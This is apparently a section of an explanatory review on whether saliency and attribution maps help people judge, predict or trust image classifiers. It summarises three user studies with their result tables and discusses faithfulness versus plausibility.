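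Researchers have rarely observed complementary performance, according to *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024), and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) still describes it as difficult to obtain. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that in most studies, explanations did no more for complementary performance than simpler aids such as showing the AI's confidence. In some, explanations made people trust the AI even when it was wrong, an effect *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had also found.

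Jin and colleagues conclude that explanations should look less plausible when the answer is wrong. For attribution maps, this aim can conflict with faithfulness. If the network mistook the mule for a horse because of the mule's head, a map altered to look odd would show the wrong reason. They also suggest showing the network's second most likely answer with its own explanation, which avoids this conflict and gives the viewer a reason to doubt the first answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* similarly suggests that an AI could explain its doubts even when it agrees with the person.

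### Checking whether an answer is right

User studies of whether maps help people have measured several things. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a network had classified photographs correctly. One group judged everyday ImageNet photographs and the other judged dog breeds. The network was right on a third of the images and wrong on a third, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool it.

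Every participant saw the photograph, the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that most increase the class score. Others saw a map from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

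| Shown with the network's answer and confidence | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Dog breed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing more** | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| **Extremal Perturbation** | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| **Map of the most noticeable object** | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| **Three similar training images** | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, although one contained no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone.

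Nguyen and colleagues also left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted the network's answer whenever its confidence passed a threshold was then right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and those with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. The object map also improved accuracy, so the heatmaps may have helped by drawing attention to the object rather than by showing what the network had used.

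The pointing game and two other localization scores correlated poorly with people's accuracy, so a map's agreement with human outlines was a poor guide even to whether it helped people. The study covers only methods with fairly readable maps. Nguyen and colleagues had dropped the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because those methods' maps seemed too noisy to be useful.

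### Predicting what a network will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, set a task that depended more directly on understanding the network. They recruited 1,150 participants and analysed data from about 240 in each of three experiments. Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the network's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers to seven new images without seeing any maps. The utility score is the accuracy of people who had studied maps divided by that of people who had not, combined over the three rounds.

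| | Husky or wolf | Leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM** | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| **Plain gradient** | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| **Map that ignores the network** | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM made people about a third more accurate at predicting its answers, while the map that did not depend on the network did not help. The ImageNet results of Nguyen and colleagues differed because participants had a different task. People can often check a photograph's label by looking at the object, but they have to learn about the network to predict its mistakes. A plausible map that marked the animal would have led participants to believe that the network relied on the animal.

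For the two kinds of fox, none of the methods improved predictions. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed where the network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. The highlighted regions looked very similar for both foxes. If a map marks an ear, for example, the viewer still doesn't know whether its shape, size or colour mattered. Even a perfectly faithful attribution map could have this limitation.

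Colin and colleagues also compared the methods' utility with their deletion scores and found a weak, if anything negative, relationship. They conclude that faithfulness measures do not predict usefulness. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from one imperfect measure, six methods and only two tasks in which the maps helped. The results do show that a developer cannot choose the most useful method by its deletion score alone.

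### Trust that does not follow understanding

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured trust and satisfaction as well as understanding. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation). For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with their maps, estimated how accurate the classifier was on that class, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

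| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points)** | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| **Wrong predictions about individual images (%)** | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| **Trust in the maps (1 to 5)** | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |

Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than users of LIME or guided backpropagation. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users, but did not differ significantly from guided backpropagation users on this measure. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. People trusted guided backpropagation about as much as Grad-CAM, although its maps hardly change with the class in an ordinary ReLU network. The guided backpropagation users had no other kind of map to compare it with. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether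 any of the maps improved understanding.

The automatic scores did no better at identifying the most helpful method. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven scores, including deletion and the share of the map inside a box around the object. Within a single method, better deletion scores went with better accuracy estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but several other scores correlated with the estimates in the opposite direction from what Kares and colleagues expected.

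### What people can judge once faithfulness is tested

None of these three studies asked people to tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one. Success at checking an answer, predicting a network's output or trusting a map does not establish success at the others. Faithfulness therefore still needs a separate test, but that test leaves several questions that only people can answer.

People still have to judge whether the network's evidence is acceptable. If tests have established that a horse classifier relies on a watermark, a person has to decide that this is a bad reason to answer "horse". Comparing the map with human knowledge is appropriate here because it evaluates the network, not the attribution method. A radiologist could similarly recognise that a network is using a hospital tag, or that an unexpected region deserves further study because it might be a real sign of disease.

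People can also judge which presentation of the same information is clearest. For example, a caption makes the bee map easier to understand without moving the highlight. Moving the highlight to the bee would make the map more convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

An odd map can prompt a useful investigation even before anyone has established that it is faithful. Zhang and colleagues consider human evaluation flawed because of confirmation bias, but still useful for debugging. A developer who sees a bright corner can cover it and check whether the score changes. A reassuring map, such as one that marks the horse, needs the same check.

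Even if a map is faithful, researchers still need to test whether it helps the people who will use it on the task they will perform. The test should include wrong predictions, since a map that helps people accept correct answers may also lead them to accept mistakes. It should also include a comparison group that sees a map made without the network. Without that group, Nguyen and colleagues might have concluded that people did better on ImageNet because the heatmaps showed them what the classifier had used.
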